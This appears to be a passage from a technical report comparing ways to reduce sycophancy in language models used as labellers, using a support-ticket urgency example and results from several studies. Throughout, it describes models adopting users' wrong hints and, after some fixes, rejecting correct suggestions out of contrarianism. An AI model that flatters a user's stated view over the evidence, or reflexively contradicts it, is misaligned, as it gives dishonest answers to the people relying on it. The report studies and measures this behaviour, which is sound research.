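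The filter has two drawbacks for labelling. A model that guesses between two answers passes half the time, so a single neutral run lets through many claims the model doesn't know. Requiring five right answers out of five would let through only about 3% of pure guesses. The filter also removes many borderline tickets, where hints have the most influence, so the model has to apply what it learned from clear tickets to borderline ones.

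Wei and colleagues tested Google's Flan-PaLM models on absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of the sums, but the models tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. After training, the larger models again rejected nearly all of them, while the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, accepted every one. On political and philosophical questions, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10% less often. General benchmark scores hardly changed.

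Every sum in the test was wrong, so a model that always disagreed would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agreement with correct sums, because the models couldn't reliably recognise correct sums even when the prompt included no opinion.

These models are long out of date, and a later comparison was less encouraging. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on data of this kind. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 57% of questions correctly without a hint and 12% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Fine-tuning raised the 12% only to 22%.

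### The same answer with and without the hint

Consistency training uses the model's own answer to the neutral prompt as the target. In Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, the output-based version works as follows for the export ticket:

1. Run the neutral prompt and save the reply, "Not urgent, because the old export page still works."
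2. Add "I suspect this is urgent" to the prompt.
3. Train the model to produce the saved reply from the prompt with the hint.

The training minimises

loss = −Σ ln P(next token of the saved reply | prompt with the hint, earlier tokens of the reply)

so the loss is small when the model finds the saved reply likely despite the hint. Nobody has to know the right label.

Chua and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5 with hints that named a random option. Some hints were therefore right, because they wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the hint, not opposed to it. They then tested the model on new tasks with wrong hints. Before training, a hint made GPT-3.5 choose the suggested answer 23 percentage points more often than without one. After training, the increase was 3 points, compared with 16 points for a control model that had extra training on its own answers without hints.

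The training also reduced the effect of some kinds of hint it hadn't included. When the prompt contained the same question with a wrong answer already filled in, like a ticket with an old label, the effect fell from 36 points to 10. When the prompt contained an argument for the wrong answer, it fell only from 67 to 59. A manager who gives a bad reason may therefore still sway a model that has learned to ignore a suspicion stated without one. Training on many paraphrases of the hints reduced the average effect of the new kinds by 37%, compared with 20% for training on a single wording.

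Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that works on activations, the model's internal values at each layer. The activation-based version minimises

loss = average of ‖h(prompt with the hint) − h₀(neutral prompt)‖²

where h is the model's activations during training and h₀ is those of the original model, which stay fixed. The average covers every layer, but only the positions in the text that both prompts share at the end. If the manager's suspicion comes first, the whole ticket follows it and can contribute to the training. If the suspicion comes last, there is almost nothing left to compare.

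In a preliminary experiment, copying all the activations from the neutral prompt into the run with the hint raised the share of questions on which Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%, which suggested how much training could achieve. Training produced less than half of that gain. The table shows the same measure for all five models. For comparison, the last two columns show results for a model trained on preference pairs and one trained to imitate old answers from GPT-3.5.

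| Model | Before | Output-based | Activation-based | Preference pairs | Old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

Both kinds of consistency training improved the Gemma models by 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and its gain from the activation-based version is within the margin of error. Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8% with that version and to 89.1% with the output-based version. Training it to imitate GPT-3.5's answers lowered that accuracy to 66.4%, which is a good reason to generate fresh target answers with the model being trained.

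Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user always prefers a wrong answer, and they tested only wrong suggestions. Their results therefore can't show whether the models ignored the suggestion or learned to treat it as evidence against an answer. The training targets reduce this risk, because the model has to match its own neutral answer, not just avoid the suggested one. But if there are only two labels and the hint always contradicts the neutral label, the model can match every target by choosing the label that wasn't hinted.

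Even if training makes a model ignore the hint completely, the model will still make the errors it makes on the neutral prompt. In the earlier example with 400 messages, such training would remove the 27 false alarms that "I suspect this is urgent" added, but it would also bring back the 8 misses that the hint corrected. Accuracy would rise from 82.75% to 87.5%, but if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, total harm would also rise, from 177 to 230. With the opposite hint, the same training would reduce total harm from 318 to 230.

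A mistaken definition is a more serious problem. A model that treats any broken feature as urgent would learn to label the export ticket "urgent" even when a manager correctly suspects that it isn't. The company can leave out tickets where the neutral label differs from a careful person's blind label. This avoids reinforcing the mistake but doesn't correct it, and the method would then need human labels.

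### Repairing the preference data

A model can learn from preference data to agree with hints, either because raters like agreement or because the hints they see are usually right. A fix has to address both causes. The proposed recipe below is based on how reward models learn and still needs testing.

Take the export message and a second version in which the customer adds, "The old export page has stopped working too, so we can't run payroll." The first message is not urgent under the guidelines, and the second is. Combining each message with each hint gives four preference pairs:

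| Pair | Old export page | Manager suspects | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Urgent | Not urgent: the old page still works. | Urgent: the export button is grey. |
| B | Works | Not urgent | Not urgent: the old page still works. | Urgent: the export button is grey. |
| C | Broken | Urgent | Urgent: they have no way to run payroll. | Not urgent: only exports are affected. |
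| D | Broken | Not urgent | Urgent: they have no way to run payroll. | Not urgent: only exports are affected. |

A team that wants to eliminate sycophancy might collect only pairs A and D, where the manager is wrong and the preferred reply disagrees. The next table shows how many preferences different rules would predict correctly.

| Rule the model could learn | Pairs A and D | All four pairs |
|---|---|---|
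| Apply the guidelines to the text | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Give the label the manager didn't suggest | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Give the label the manager suggested | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Always answer "urgent" | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

If the training data contains only pairs A and D, a model can do as well by contradicting the manager as by reading the ticket, and contradicting is easier. If managers' hints are right 80% of the time, a model that always contradicts them will label only 20% of tickets correctly. Training only on pairs A and B would cause a different problem, because always answering "not urgent" would fit both. The data therefore needs both right and wrong hints for each label.

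Balancing the data this way requires no new ratings. Pairs A and B contain the same replies, as do C and D, so the company can copy each pair and reverse the hint. This works only if the replies don't mention the manager's opinion. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) also mixed two directions when training audio models, with three examples of misleading feedback for each example of the opposite kind. That ratio still favours a model that never changes its answer in response to feedback.

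The rater should label the message before seeing the hint or the replies. If only one reply gives that label, it wins automatically. If both do, the rater can choose the clearer one. The manager who wrote the hint shouldn't be the rater, because they already know the hinted label.

The company can audit its existing pairs by giving each message a blind label and marking whether the manager's hint matched it. Suppose that in 200 pairs, one reply agrees with the manager and the other doesn't, and the hint was right in 160. The agreeing reply won 150 of those 160 comparisons and 24 of the other 40, so raters rewarded the wrong label in 60% of the cases where the manager was wrong. This is hard to see in the overall rate, because the agreeing reply won 87% of all comparisons, which looks close to the 80% the blind labels support. The preferences need reversing in the 24 pairs where the wrong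 label won and in the 10 where the agreeing reply lost even though the hint was right.

The pairs should also include notes with new, checkable facts. If the manager writes that the customer rang to say the old page has failed, and the guidelines allow that evidence, the preferred reply should change. Without such pairs, the model may learn to ignore everything a manager writes.

Training on balanced pairs doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid sycophancy. Blank and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can pick it up from differences between the models that wrote the replies, so one model should write both replies in a pair. Developers also can't rely on editing sycophancy out of the reward model afterwards, since Fein and colleagues tried this and failed.

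The closest practical test is the preference-pair comparison by Irpan and colleagues. In each pair, the preferred reply was the model's answer to the neutral prompt and the rejected one was its answer to the hinted prompt. This was the best method for the smallest model and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irpan and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may be that Gemini often chose the same option in both replies, so many pairs taught it only differences in wording.

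### Changing activations while the model runs

Activation steering shifts a model's internal values each time it answers, without changing its weights. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to five models with 8 billion parameters. The prompts contained a four-option exam question and an endorsement of a wrong answer by one or two invented experts.

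For each answer that followed the experts, the researchers estimated which five tokens in the prompt had contributed most to it. They replaced those tokens with blanks, ran the prompt again and recorded how the activations at one layer changed. The average change over up to 50 such cases gave a direction, and they shifted the model's activations along it. (The printed formula adds the direction associated with the influential tokens, although weakening their influence would seem to require subtracting it.)

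The share of answers that matched the experts fell in all 30 combinations of model and prompt. The largest drop was from 96% to 25%, and several other results ended at 24% or 25%.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers asked each question three times, once with each wrong option as the hint. If a model ignores the hints, its answer is the same all three times, and a wrong answer matches exactly one of the three hints. So for a model that ignores hints,

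share matching the hint = (1 − accuracy) / 3

A model that got 65% of the questions right would match the hint about 12% of the time. A share of 25% corresponds to an accuracy of 25%, the same as guessing among four options. The steered models were therefore either still following some of the hints or answering little better than chance. Nguyen and colleagues report no accuracy after steering, so it is hard to tell which. They also chose the layer and strength of the shift that gave the lowest share of matches, which could favour a setting that damages the model's ability to answer.

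In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried a more selective method on Llama 3.1 8B. They had a model rewrite its replies in steps, from strongly rejecting the user's view to strongly flattering it. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to find the features that became more active at each step. They set such features to zero while the model answered.

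On 50 scenarios about people's opinions, the best version of the new method and the best ordinary prompt both scored 0.33, on a scale where lower means less sycophantic. An older steering method scored 0.43. Other versions of the new method scored up to 0.48, so the choice of features and settings matters a lot. The scale measures whether a reply validates the user, avoids directness or accepts the user's framing, so a labeller could improve on all three and still return the label its manager hinted at.

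### Overcorrection

Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that a model had answered incorrectly and added a remark in which an unsure user suggested the correct answer. The table shows how often each model accepted the suggestion.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 61% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic data | 35% | 27% | 47% |
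| Rewarding correct final answers | 48% | 36% | 50% |
| Also rewarding useful reasoning steps | 72% | 65% | 80% |

Beigi and colleagues call the low figures overcorrection. They give no figures for the untrained models without a reasoning prompt, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The last row shows their own method, which searches for lines of reasoning that make the model more certain of the correct answer and rewards each useful step. It also raised Qwen's accuracy with wrong hints from 12% to 50%, so a model can become harder to mislead and still accept many correct suggestions. But the method needs known answers and access to the model's probabilities.

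A low acceptance rate can mean that the model ignores the user and keeps its own wrong answer, which is acceptable, even intended, in a labeller that should use only the text. It can also mean that the model rejects the right answer because the user suggested it, which is contrarian labelling. Beigi and colleagues' test can't distinguish these cases because it starts from the model's wrong answers.

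Resistance to hints can also make a model less willing to accept good evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues gave models suggestions that were right half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions that came from the user, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the source was described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Even if every suggestion Opus 5 adopted from the trustworthy source was right, it still rejected nearly half of the right ones. Within a single model, prompts and steering that reduced deference to the user also reduced deference to trustworthy sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated.

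Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside two smaller open models. They picked 1,000 weights out of billions, based only on their role in sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to normal, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the damage.

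Steering seems to carry a similar risk. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis in which steering against sycophancy also suppressed agreement with users who were right, and extends the finding to models correcting their own mistakes. Prompts can have the same effect. In *SWAY*, a plain instruction not to be sycophantic made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree with users more.

The support company can detect contrarian labelling by checking messages where the hint matches the neutral label, which the harmful and helpful flip rates leave out. In the 400-message example, the model labels 110 messages urgent under the neutral prompt. The company adds "I suspect this is urgent" to those messages and runs the trained model again. If 15 labels change to "not urgent", compared with only 3 on a neutral rerun, the model is reacting against the manager's hint. A separate set of messages with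 new, confirmed facts would show whether the model still changes its label when it should.

### What each approach requires

| Approach | Access needed | Labels needed | Tested on | Tested with right hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic claims | Fine-tuning | Yes | Opinions, sums and factual questions | Yes, with low acceptance |
| Output-based consistency | Fine-tuning | No, but they help to filter errors | Multiple-choice questions | No |
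| Activation-based consistency | Weights and activations | No, but they help to filter errors | Multiple-choice questions | No |
| Balanced preference pairs | Preference training | Yes, blind labels | Not yet tested in this form | No |
| Activation steering | Activations at run time | Depends on the method | Multiple-choice questions and opinions | Not in the two steering papers above |

Multiple-choice questions resemble classification because the model picks from a fixed list, but their answers are mostly facts or deductions, while an urgency label depends on guidelines the company wrote. Wei and colleagues trained on classification data but tested on other tasks. It is therefore uncertain how well any of these methods would work on borderline tickets.

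A company that rents a commercial model usually can't see its activations, which rules out steering and activation-based training. Output-based consistency training may still be possible, since Chua and colleagues did it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But this method trains the model to give the label it already gives to the neutral prompt, so a company that can remove the hint from the prompt can get that label without training.
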